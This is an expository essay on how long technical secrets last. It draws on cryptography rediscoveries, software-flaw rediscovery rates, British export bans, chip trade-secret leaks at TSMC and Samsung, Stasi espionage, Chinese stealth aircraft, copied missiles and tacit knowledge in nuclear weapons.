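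Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and Williamson's type of key agreement in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially Cocks's method in 1977. The general idea had stayed secret for six years before outsiders rediscovered it, Williamson's method for two and Cocks's for four. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had devised another public-key scheme in 1974, so at least three groups were working on the idea within a few years of one another. The number theory they needed was old, and the spread of computer networks had given people outside governments a reason to want secure messages.

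Differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking codes, stayed secret for longer. The attacker obtains encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. Differences that appear more often than chance would produce reveal information about the key. IBM's designers knew the technique by 1974, while working on the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and strengthened the cipher against it. They kept the technique secret after discussions with the National Security Agency, because it also worked against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Shamir, one of the RSA inventors, rediscovered and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, revealed the earlier discovery in 1994.

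That secret lasted about 16 years even though the cipher itself was public. Biham and Shamir found that the cipher resisted their attack surprisingly well and that small changes to its design made it much weaker. The design had contained evidence of the attack since the 1970s, but outsiders could not recognize it until they had worked out the attack themselves.

Four rediscoveries in a total of 28 years of secrecy would give a rate of 14% a year. That is probably too high, because the calculation leaves out any idea that GCHQ or IBM found and outsiders never did. Three of the four also came from one burst of work on the same subject.

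### Flaws in software

Software flaws give larger samples. An intelligence agency or a criminal who finds a flaw can use it to break into computers while the software's maker is unaware of it and so cannot repair it. Each undisclosed flaw is a small technical secret that anyone else who examines the program might find.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examines more than 200 software flaws for which a private group had built working attacks. The flaws stayed publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile. If flaws became public at a constant rate, an average of 6.9 years would imply about 14% a year rather than 5.7%, but Ablon and Bogart calculated the two figures in different ways.

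Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), estimated that 15% to 20% of software flaws are independently found again within a year. They counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 serious flaws that researchers had reported to the makers of software such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each team could observe. Chrome and Android attract many bug hunters, who use similar tools and often work for rewards, so their searches overlap. The private group chose flaws it could exploit and may have preferred ones that others would struggle to find. Ablon and Bogart could also detect a rediscovery only if it became public. If another agency had found the same flaw and kept it secret, they would not have counted it, so 5.7% is better read as the risk of public rediscovery than as the risk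 that any rival finds the flaw.

The table converts the various rates into the chance that a discovery goes 20 years without a repeat, assuming a constant risk.

| Kind of discovery | Chance of rediscovery per year | Chance of none in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Patented inventions (Clancy's rough upper estimate) | 0.8% | 85% |
| Ordinary scientific papers (Clancy) | 2% to 3% | 54% to 67% |
| Stockpiled software flaws (Ablon and Bogart) | 5.7% | 31% |
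| Important scientific ideas (Clancy's illustration) | 10% | 12% |
| Flaws reported to software makers (Herr, Schneier and Morris) | 15% to 20% | 1% to 4% |

Few programs survive unchanged for 20 years, so the software figures are useful mainly for comparison. Both studies also predate the AI systems that now search code for flaws. Thousands of people can use the same model to search the same program, which should make them more likely to find the same flaws. But defenders can do this too and may repair a flaw before a second attacker finds it.

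### Seekers, shared knowledge and a known answer

The simplest influence on the rate is the number of people looking. If separate teams each have a 2% chance per year of finding something, the hazard rate is about 0.02 per year with one team and about 0.1 with five. Merton criticized governments on the same grounds when they wanted to save money by funding only one group per problem. He warned that having fewer groups could make a discovery "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

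People also need much the same background to ask the same question. When the First World War cut German scientists off from those in the Allied countries, citations to work from the other side fell by 85%. The titles of their papers also grew less alike each year, according to research that Clancy describes. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subjects that few Americans worked on. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that people there had worked extensively on such problems. Isolation can therefore protect a discovery for decades by leading outsiders to work on something else.

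People in unrelated fields can make the same discovery if their problems have the same structure. *Re-inventing Willis* lists seven separate origins of the branching process, the mathematics of things that multiply at random, such as families or neutrons. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine Cournot had worked it out by the 1840s. Francis Galton and Henry Watson found it again in the 1870s while studying the extinction of surnames, as did David Hawkins and Stanislaw Ulam at Los Alamos in 1944. Nobody was hiding the earlier work, but the later discoverers had not read it and found it quicker to derive what they needed.

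Knowing that an answer exists speeds up the search because researchers don't have to worry that the problem is impossible. Cocks had this advantage, since Ellis had already shown that a solution was possible in principle. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman did not, because Diffie and Hellman had described what a public-key cipher would have to do but had not proved that one existed. They spent part of their time trying to prove that none did, yet they found a method within months of reading Diffie and Hellman's paper. A clear statement of the problem had been enough to get the right people working on it, and GCHQ had kept its own statement of the problem secret as well as the solution.

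## How industrial processes leak to rivals

A firm seldom has to reinvent a competitor's manufacturing process, because the people who run it can change jobs and the companies that supply the machines usually have other customers. For more than a century, Britain tried to prevent this by law, first by keeping skilled workers from going abroad and later by restricting machines as well. The laws have clear start and end dates, so historians can judge how well they worked.

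### Britain's bans on workers and machines

Parliament passed the first general law against luring skilled workers abroad in 1718, when it worried mostly about iron founders and watchmakers. There were few reliable textbooks or journals, so the best way to steal an innovation was to bribe a workman to leave his employer, according to a book extract from Grove Atlantic. After mid-century, foreign spies turned to textiles. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings. He worked for the French government for several decades, collecting tools and samples in England and persuading experienced workmen to move to France.

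Parliament responded with more laws. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists eight acts on textiles alone between 1695 and 1786. An act of 1786 also banned the export of equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather, and in 1799 Parliament extended the rules on enticing workers to cover coal miners. The ban on emigration lasted until 1824 and the ban on exporting textile machinery until 1843.

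Jeremy, who worked through the Board of Trade's records, concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. Some artisans lied. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler, wrote to his mother from Boston in January 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got out of England with his tools without taking a false oath. He answered with a joke from a seventeenth-century poem, that an oath belongs to whoever imposes it and not to the man who takes it for convenience. The officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

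Machines were harder to hide than skills, but smugglers still loaded them at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's research, attributes this to the weakness of the British state. Customs officers could not catch enough smugglers, and diplomats could rarely identify lawbreakers abroad. The exception was an energetic consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them. A modern government could enforce an export ban better, and the post notes that many foreign firms now go out of their way to obey American export rules.

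The law also failed to keep up with changes in where the knowledge was held. At first individual artisans held it, then small teams of specialists, and eventually much of it was contained in machine tools and drawings. Parliament allowed artisans to emigrate from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting textile machines until 1843. Between those years, a machine maker could legally move to France and build machines there that he could not legally export from Britain.

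Samuel Slater, the most famous emigrant, sailed for America in 1789, while both bans were in force. He had trained in the Derbyshire mill of Jedediah Strutt, a business partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered frame had made it possible to spin cotton in factories. By the usual account Slater took no drawings with him, but by the end of 1790 he had machines of Arkwright's type spinning cotton in Pawtucket, Rhode Island.

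Arkwright patented the frame in 1769, and about 21 years passed before Slater got it working in America. Slater had the right training and needed about a year after he arrived. The bans could have caused at most 21 years of delay in this case, and they probably caused much less, because for much of that time Americans were fighting a war or recovering from it and had little money for factories. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy's study of the Philadelphia region, attributes the timing there to markets and technical constraints as well as to people's efforts to help or hinder the transfer.

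### Workers and suppliers

Hiring people is still the most direct way to get a process. Bicron's founders, who took Harshaw's crystal-growing processes with them, are an extreme example. A worker can also use a secret to get a job. Wang (2026), in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*, reports that a former employee of the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix leaked image-sensor technology to Chinese companies while applying for jobs, including at Huawei's chip unit. The Seoul High Court upheld the prison sentence.

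Many more people receive job offers than are approached by spies. Quist's estimate of one traitor per 100,000 people was for holders of security clearances, who would have had to betray their country. An engineer who moves to a competitor may be acting legally, and even a court can struggle to distinguish the engineer's general skill from the former employer's secrets.

Suppliers are a less obvious risk. A machine maker needs to know how customers use its machines, and it generally sells to their rivals too. Taiwan's TSMC, the largest company that makes chips to other firms' designs, had such a leak involving its 2-nanometer process, then its most advanced. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), an engineer named Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the marketing department of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with equipment. From mid-2023 he met former colleagues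 in restaurants and private homes. They logged in to TSMC's database remotely and someone photographed the screen with a phone, which gave him more than ten confidential documents.

A court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other engineers to between two and six years. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court rejected the last appeals on July 30, 2026. A Tokyo Electron employee also admitted destroying evidence and received a suspended sentence (謝, *台積電洩密案*, 2026). Yet TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, had told shareholders in June that TSMC and Tokyo Electron still had a good supply relationship (DIGITIMES, *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變*, 2026). Although TSMC can punish an engineer, it presumably could not replace a major equipment supplier without hurting itself.

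Photographing a screen takes no technical skill. TSMC could record who opened a file, but its logs would not show that someone had photographed the screen. In another TSMC case, prosecutors have accused a former deputy manager of copying 21 confidential documents (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). They found him while investigating an alleged spy network with links to the Chinese military.

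### Patents and the product itself

Patents disclose the inventions they protect, but they often leave out what matters most to a rival. The economist Edwin Mansfield found in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that some innovators stayed ahead because long experience with related products and processes had given them know-how that patents do not disclose.

His figures on patents come from a sample of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Competitors had imitated 60% of the successful patented ones within four years. He asked the firms how much each patent had raised the cost of imitating the product, and the median answer was 11%. It was about 30% for prescription drugs and about 7% in electronics and machinery. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the firm would have had to publish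 information it was keeping secret.

Publication also takes time to have an effect. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, used citations to trace how ideas move between American firms. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Those figures include delays in publishing the later work, so they overstate how long a careful reader needs, but firms evidently do not use a disclosed secret immediately.

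Rivals can also buy the product and take it apart. How much they learn depends on their instruments, which improve over time. The economic historian Petra Moser studied this with the catalogs of nineteenth-century world's fairs, which list both patented and unpatented inventions. Most were unpatented. Inventors relied on patents mainly in industries such as machinery, where a competitor could see how the product worked. Chemists had preferred secrecy, since a powder or dye revealed little about how it was made. They turned toward patents in the later nineteenth century as analytical chemistry improved, helped by the periodic table.

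That shift suggests that chemists no longer expected their secrets to last as long, although nobody had stolen anything and their precautions had not changed. A secret in a product on sale can therefore become less safe every year. By Mansfield's time, secrecy often gave new drugs little protection. He wrote that without patents, it would often have been cheap and quick to work out what was in a new drug and start making it.

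A process usually leaks more slowly than a product, because the firm can keep it inside the factory and a rival cannot buy a sample. Firms still worry about leaks, and a rival that steals a process can hide it in its own factory too. In a 1974 survey reported by Mansfield (1984) in *R&D and Innovation*, chemical companies expected to introduce 72% of their entirely new products to foreign markets by making them in their own subsidiaries there. They expected to do the same with only 17% of entirely new processes, and planned to use the other 83% at home and export the output. They said that a process was harder to control once it had gone abroad, and that it was much harder to tell whether a foreign firm was illegally copying a process than a product.

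### How quickly rivals learn, and how quickly they copy

In 1985 Mansfield published what he described as the first systematic study of how fast industrial information leaks, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and they learned in detail what a new one was and how it worked within about a year.

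A one-year average corresponds to a hazard rate of about 1 per year, five times the rate implied by the Defense Science Board's guess for tightly held military secrets. If that rate stayed constant, fewer than one secret in 100 would last five years. The comparison is rough because Mansfield's average covers ordinary innovations by firms that lacked military-style guards or security clearances and often had little reason to hide the innovations.

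A rival that knows how a product works still needs time and money to bring its own version to market. For the 48 products, Mansfield compared how long the innovator took, from the start of applied research to the first sale, with how long a legal imitator took. The imitator took about 70% as long and spent about 65% as much. The figures for 34 of the products came from actual imitations. Nobody had yet copied the other 14, so the innovating firms supplied estimates.

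Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator needed either less than 40% or more than 100% of the innovator's time. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had a technological edge in the field.

Together, the two sets of results show why an early leak about a firm's plans may do more harm than a later one about details. If a product takes four years to develop, an imitator needs 2.8 years. A rival that starts only when the details leak, a year after the launch, will be 3.8 years behind. A rival that hears of the project 18 months after it begins, and starts at once, will be on the market about four months after the innovator. With no finished product to study, this rival might well need longer than 2.8 years, but it could take almost three and a half years longer and still launch before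 the other rival.

In some industries, inventors have stayed ahead even after giving their knowledge away. In *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, Bessen and Nuvolari studied three groups of nineteenth-century firms that openly shared technical improvements with competitors. The firms with the new technology kept earning high profits for a decade or more. Suppose the old method costs $10 per unit and the new one $6. If the firms using the new method cannot yet supply the whole market, buyers still need the old producers, and the price stays near $10. Each firm with the new method then earns a margin of about $4 per unit, before the cost of its equipment, and loses nothing by sharing improvements with the others.

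This arrangement works only while something other than knowledge limits the new method. Bessen and Nuvolari say a common limit was the small number of people who could build, install, run and maintain the machines. The British government was therefore right to try to guard the country's artisans in the eighteenth century, although it failed.

### What the Stasi's spying was worth

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police and intelligence service, kept a database of the scientific and technical material that its informants in the West sent back. The database survived the collapse of the regime by luck. It contains 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, each with its date of arrival, a registration number for the source and keywords describing the content.

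Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used these records to estimate that without the theft, the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital.

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), an earlier version of the study, explains the method in detail. Glitz and Meyersson assigned the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 branches of industry to measure how much stolen information each branch received and when. They then checked whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more over the next three years in branches that had received more information, allowing for the initial gap and for each side's own research, which they measured by patent applications.

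One difficulty is that the Stasi may have spied hardest where East Germany was about to fall behind or already expected to catch up. Glitz and Meyersson addressed this in two ways. First, they used only the flow of information expected from informants in place since 1970, before the Stasi knew what it would later need. Second, they examined what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, often for reasons such as retirement. Both approaches gave larger estimated effects than their main analysis. They also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that never saw the stolen material, and found practically no effect.

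The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In the 2017 version, East German productivity was about 35% of the West German level in 1989, and by the published estimate it would have been about 30% without the spying. But the 2017 version's main estimate, converted to the same terms, was a loss of only about 6%, so the result evidently depends a good deal on how the model is built. By either estimate, two decades of very successful espionage left most of the gap in place.

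Most of what the Stasi collected was probably of little use. From 1980 it graded many of the items it received, and it marked 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". Glitz and Meyersson estimated that these had by far the largest effect on productivity, and they detected no effect from the average items, which made up most of the material. But items with low grades also seemed to help, so the Stasi's graders may not have been very good judges.

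The effect of the information also depended on how advanced the recipient already was. In the quarter of cases where East German industry was closest to the West German level, the estimated effect was about 12 times as large as in the quarter where it was furthest behind. Engineers often didn't know how to use a stolen document unless they were already close to making the product themselves.

Espionage kept East Germany from falling much further behind in electronics, but the field moved faster than the country could copy. Electronics was the Stasi's main target, and about two-thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to a branch concerned computers or electronics. By 1970 East German experts had acquired and reverse engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 a factory in Dresden was building 80 to 100 computers a year. Even so, West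 German productivity in the sector was 376% above the East German level in 1972 and 416% above it in 1989. In the 2017 simulation, the gap would have reached 562% without espionage.

The spying also displaced some research at home. Branches that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents afterward. In the 2017 simulation, if East Germany had given up espionage, it would have done more research of its own and made up about a quarter of the loss.

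The historian Kristie Macrakis, who worked on the Stasi's files before the two economists, judged the spying much more harshly than they did. According to Gudrais's *The Seductions of Snooping*, she thought it was mostly futile as a way to overtake the West, and that East Germany would have done better to invest in innovation. She believed a scientific establishment built on copies could never lead. Meyersson does not really disagree, and OODA Loop quotes him calling espionage "a way to keep up" rather than a strategy for becoming a world leader. There is little reliable information on what the espionage cost, so it is hard to say whether keeping up was worth it.

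### Samsung's recipe and CXMT

Macrakis thought East German espionage reached its limits when the country tried to make a one-megabit memory chip. The optical firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples in November 1986, and informants delivered the technology in 1988, but this could not make East Germany a leading chipmaker. A Chinese company has since got much further with a memory-chip process that, according to a South Korean court, came from Samsung.

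Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won, more than $1 billion, on a process for making 18-nanometer DRAM, the chips that computers use as working memory. In 2016 it became the first company to develop one. The recipe lists more than 600 steps, with the equipment and conditions for each. CXMT, founded in Hefei in 2016, began mass production of 18-nanometer DRAM in 2023, becoming the fourth company in the world to do so.

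In *“100% 삼성 것”* ("100% Samsung's"), 채 (2026) tells the story from the trial of Jeon, a former Samsung manager who moved to Hefei after 28 years at the company. CXMT offered Korean engineers at least twice their previous pay after tax, and some joined through a fertilizer company it had set up. By Jeon's account, CXMT's first version of the recipe was poor. Then an engineer named Park arrived. Investigators found that he had copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages in September 2016, before leaving Samsung. CXMT soon completed its 615-step recipe, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterward.

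In April 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison for his part in the leak. The court counted in his favor a doubt about whether Samsung had paid its people enough for keeping its secrets. He had denied everything at the trial but confessed during his appeal in September. He is certain that the recipe was Samsung's, partly because of an inference. In 2018 CXMT ordered all the equipment for its target capacity at once, for 1.5 trillion won, and Jeon testified that nobody would do this without a recipe that was sure to work. This argument is reasonable, but Jeon was hoping for a shorter sentence.

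Most of the other defendants say they knew of no stolen recipe and that the Korean engineers developed the process from their combined experience and memory. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* summarizes the prosecutors' account of a more deliberate effort, a plan called Project Hefei drawn up around August 2016. Under the plan, CXMT was to obtain the recipe by September, hire key engineers by October, finish development by July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month from August 2018. The case is still in the courts. In February 2026 the Supreme Court sent back the conviction of another former Samsung manager, Kim, because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and passing on the secrets.

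If the investigators are right, Samsung's recipe stayed secret from CXMT for less than a year. Samsung's lead lasted about seven years, and CXMT reached mass production roughly five years later than the alleged plan required. Even with the recipe, experienced Korean engineers and a lot of money, CXMT had to learn to run more than 600 steps reliably.

Investigators, not Samsung's security, discovered the leak in 2022. They were looking into a different case involving Kim when they searched a server and found a presentation file with photographs of the recipe. Park later complained that he had told people not to take pictures. Without the photographs, it might still seem that the engineers had worked from memory.

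## Stealth aircraft, missiles and chip machines: having the design but not the ability

Rivals took far longer to match American stealth aircraft than CXMT took to match Samsung's memory chips, although the theory behind stealth was never secret. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how the edges of an object scatter radio waves. Soviet officials apparently allowed its publication because they saw no military use for it. The US Air Force translated the work in 1971. A few years later Denys Overholser, a mathematician at the aircraft maker Lockheed, realized that a computer could use the method to predict how strongly an aircraft of a given shape would show up on radar.

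Lockheed first flew a small stealth demonstrator in December 1977 and the F-117 on June 18, 1981. The F-117 entered service in October 1983 as the first operational stealth aircraft. The Pentagon had announced in August 1980 that it could build planes that were hard to detect on radar, but it did not admit that the F-117 existed until November 1988. So when the F-117 entered service, other governments had known for three years that stealth was feasible and had been able to read the theory for 21 years.

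The Soviet Union never fielded a stealth aircraft. Russia's air force received its first production Su-57, a stealth fighter, in December 2020, 58 years after Ufimtsev's publication. China fielded a stealth fighter a few years earlier, after taking a great deal of information from the Americans.

### What China obtained

On March 27, 1999, a Serbian missile battery shot down an F-117. The political scientists Gilli and Gilli (2019) write in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that China obtained the aircraft and could examine its stealth features. China can't have obtained the whole aircraft, since a museum in Belgrade still displays several large pieces.

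Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had helped design the B-2 stealth bomber's propulsion system, worked for China between 2003 and 2005, designing an exhaust nozzle to make a cruise missile harder to detect by its heat. A jury in Hawaii convicted him in 2010, and he received 32 years in prison. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, told hackers in China which people and files at American defense companies to target. From 2008 to 2014, they took data on the C-17 transport plane and two stealth fighters, the F-22 and F-35. Su pleaded guilty in 2016 and received just under four years. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers also entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including blueprints of stealth fighters.

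China's stealth fighter, the J-20, first flew on January 11, 2011, so much of the hacking came too late to shape the first prototype, though it may have helped with later versions. Gilli and Gilli say the J-20 entered service in the fall of 2017, while Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, says late 2016.

| American aircraft | Chinese counterpart | Gap |
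|---|---|---|
| F-117, first flight, June 1981 | J-20, first flight, January 2011 | 29.5 years |
| F-117, in service, October 1983 | J-20, in service, late 2016 or fall 2017 | 33 to 34 years |
| F-22, in service, December 2005 | J-20, in service, late 2016 or fall 2017 | 11 to 12 years |
| B-2 bomber | H-20 bomber, not yet in service in June 2025 | 27 years and counting |

The bomber figure comes from Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025). No row compares exact equivalents. The F-22 is a fairer match for the J-20, a modern fighter, than the F-117, a slow attack aircraft from the 1970s. But the United States was the only country with stealth aircraft of any kind for 33 or 34 years.

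According to Gilli and Gilli, China started work on a stealth fighter only in the late 1990s, about 15 years after the F-117 entered service. The work then took about 20 years.

### The complexity argument

Gilli and Gilli tried to explain why so much stolen information had produced so little. Political scientists had generally assumed that a rising power can let its rivals pay for research and then copy the results cheaply. Gilli and Gilli argue that this works only if the copier can easily acquire the necessary laboratories, factories and skilled workers, and only if the inventor's know-how spreads to others. They think the growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet.

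A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts may interfere with each other, and the number of pairs rises from about 125,000 with 500 parts to 45 billion with 300,000, although most pairs never interact. Software has grown too, from 1,000 lines in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. Tolerances have also shrunk. Three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can spoil a stealth aircraft's concealment from radar.

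The knowledge is also spread across more people. A team of 50 engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector from the F-35 program could bring only a small part of what a rival needed.

Gilli and Gilli's main evidence is a comparison between two rising powers, imperial Germany and modern China. In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made every other one obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its naval chief ignored intelligence about the new design and held back research on turbines. Even so, Germany had comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45% of British ones. China had far more foreign help and stolen data, but after 20 years it had a fighter, the J-20, that they considered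 inferior to the F-22. China spent some $22 billion on aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015 but was still putting Russian engines in some J-20s in 2018.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. Gilli and Gilli say that copying saved China only 14 to 20% per aircraft, but the prices they quote, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply savings of 16 to 30%. They also cite a 2017 American study that found that restarting F-22 production after a six-year break would cost $10 billion. They treat this as the cost of copying with perfect knowledge, but any country reopening a closed production line would have to pay for new tooling and suppliers, even if it had lost none of the knowledge.

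The submarine propeller example also shows that a country can sometimes buy the ability it lacks. John Walker's spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought suitable machines from Toshiba Machine in Japan, with controls from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, in breach of Western export rules.

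### What China built after 2019

The strongest objection to Gilli and Gilli is how many J-20 stealth fighters China has built since they wrote. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, by Justin Bronk, estimates that China had about 50 J-20s in 2020 and was building around 20 a year. By mid-2025 about 300 had entered service, and later that year production had reportedly reached about 120 a year. Bronk expects about 1,000 by 2030. Andreas Rupprecht, who tracks Chinese military aircraft, told Newdick that China had probably taken delivery of about 500 by mid-2026. The US Air Force has 185 F-22s, of which 143 are assigned to combat units.

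The engines have improved too. Newdick reports that production J-20s now have Chinese engines instead of Russian ones. In 2019, The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* still listed engines and aerospace software among the key technologies in which China lagged. Bronk now calls the upgraded J-20A technologically mature. China is also acquiring a second stealth fighter, the J-35, and in 2025 it was flying at least two next-generation prototypes.

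Outsiders can count aircraft from satellite images and serial numbers, but they have no comparable way to measure how well a J-20 avoids detection by radar. General Kenneth Wilsbach, who then commanded American air forces in the Pacific, said in 2022 that the J-20 was nothing "to lose a lot of sleep over", but admitted that he had had little chance to assess it. China builds 120 J-20s a year, which suggests that the aircraft works.

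Gilli and Gilli argued that China could not catch up at a fraction of the usual time and cost, not that it was bound to fail. They still look right about the time. China took about 20 years to get the J-20 into service, roughly as long as the United States took with the F-22. But China started from Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s, so matching the American pace may itself be a sign that foreign technology helped a lot. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's recent progress to a strategy of absorbing foreign inventions.

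Their pessimism about how soon China might narrow the gap has proved less accurate. A lead that rests on ability can last for decades and then shrink quickly. Once China had the factories and the people, production rose sixfold in about five years, and China can use the same experience for its next aircraft.

Chinese designers also had better tools than the F-117's designers. The F-117 is made of flat panels because Lockheed's computers in the 1970s could not handle curved surfaces. By the late 1990s, computers no longer had that limit. Gilli and Gilli reply that computers do not replace experience, citing the American F/A-18 fighter, where computer models failed to predict a fault and engineers had to solve it by flight testing. That is a good reason to doubt that software makes stealth easy, but it doesn't show that the problem was as hard in 2000 as in 1975.

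### Missiles that rivals copied quickly

Simple weapons can be copied quickly. The American Sidewinder, a missile that steers toward the heat of an aircraft's engine, entered service in 1956. It had few moving parts and about as much electronics as a household radio. On September 24, 1958, during fighting over the Taiwan Strait, one hit a Chinese fighter and lodged in it without exploding. China passed the missile to the Soviet Union, where engineers took it apart. A Soviet missile designer later compared the captured Sidewinder to a university course. The Soviet version, the K-13, was in service by the early 1960s.

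The American lead was about five years, and Soviet engineers needed only two or three of those years after they got the sample. China had the missile first but produced its own version only later in the 1960s, relying on Soviet documents. The Soviet engineers, who were more experienced, learned more from the same missile.

The Scud, a Soviet ballistic missile descended from Germany's wartime V-2, spread mostly by sale. The Soviet Union supplied it to several countries, including Egypt and Iraq. Egypt passed some to North Korea around 1980, and in 1984 North Korea tested missiles it described as its own. North Korea sold about 100 to Iran in the late 1980s. Iraq lengthened its Scuds so they could reach Tehran.

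Markus Schiller, a German missile engineer, argued in a 2012 report for RAND that North Korea had probably received missiles or parts from the Soviet Union and later Russia. The usual account is that North Korea reverse engineered the Egyptian missiles, but Schiller thought this unlikely because it had conducted far too few tests for a country that was learning to build rockets. If he is right, the Scud is a better example of a seller ending a technical lead than of reverse engineering.

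The Scud was also obsolete by American standards. It gave nobody an advantage over the United States, but it could still hit Tehran. Quist had made the same point about crude nuclear weapons.

### The Cox Report

In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, said that China had stolen classified information on seven American thermonuclear warheads, including the W-88, the most modern in the arsenal. It said the thefts gave China design information "on a par with our own".

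American intelligence agencies had published a more cautious assessment a month earlier. They agreed that China had obtained classified information through espionage and that this had probably sped up Chinese work. But they could not tell whether China had complete designs, and they thought that published material and the Chinese scientists' own research had also contributed. In December 1999 a Stanford group that included the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky found that the committee had got some important facts wrong and had drawn unwarranted conclusions.

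The evidence was also unclear. Much of the concern went back to a Chinese document that an informant handed over in 1995, and the CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had been directing him. It is still not known why China would want to reveal what it knew. The FBI focused its investigation on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist. Prosecutors never charged him with spying for China, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling secret information.

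The committee thought China could deploy a new mobile missile, the DF-31, as soon as 2002. China deployed it around 2006, about 16 years after the W-88 entered American service. Even if the committee was right about the thefts, China did not quickly turn the information into a matching force, although a government content with a small nuclear arsenal may not have been in a hurry.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

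Some of the delay in these cases comes from tacit knowledge, which is skill that documents don't convey. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols. Explicit knowledge can therefore be stored in a file, and a spy can copy it.

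MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, looked for tacit knowledge in the history of nuclear weapons and in interviews with their designers. The wartime physicists expected little trouble with the bomb itself once they had the plutonium or uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in *The Independent* that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

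Later atomic bomb programs did not go much faster than the first, although their scientists knew that the bomb worked and had more physics to draw on. Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union took slightly longer than the United States, and Britain took more than five years, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. If explicit knowledge were most of what a country needed, the later programs should have been quicker.

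MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that if designers stopped designing and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an important though qualified sense, even with every document still in the archive. Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, builds on the idea and includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

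The timing evidence has a weakness. Britain and the Soviet Union were poorer than the United States and badly damaged by the war, and the Soviet program spent much of its time finding uranium and running reactors. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins by listing what a country needs besides skill, including nuclear material, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A shortage of any of these would slow a program even if its scientists had all the necessary skill.

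Later teams also start with better tools, as the physicists in the Livermore experiment did. Someone reviving nuclear weapons after a long gap would have far better computers and machine tools than those physicists had, so reinvention might be quicker than invention even if no experienced designer were alive.

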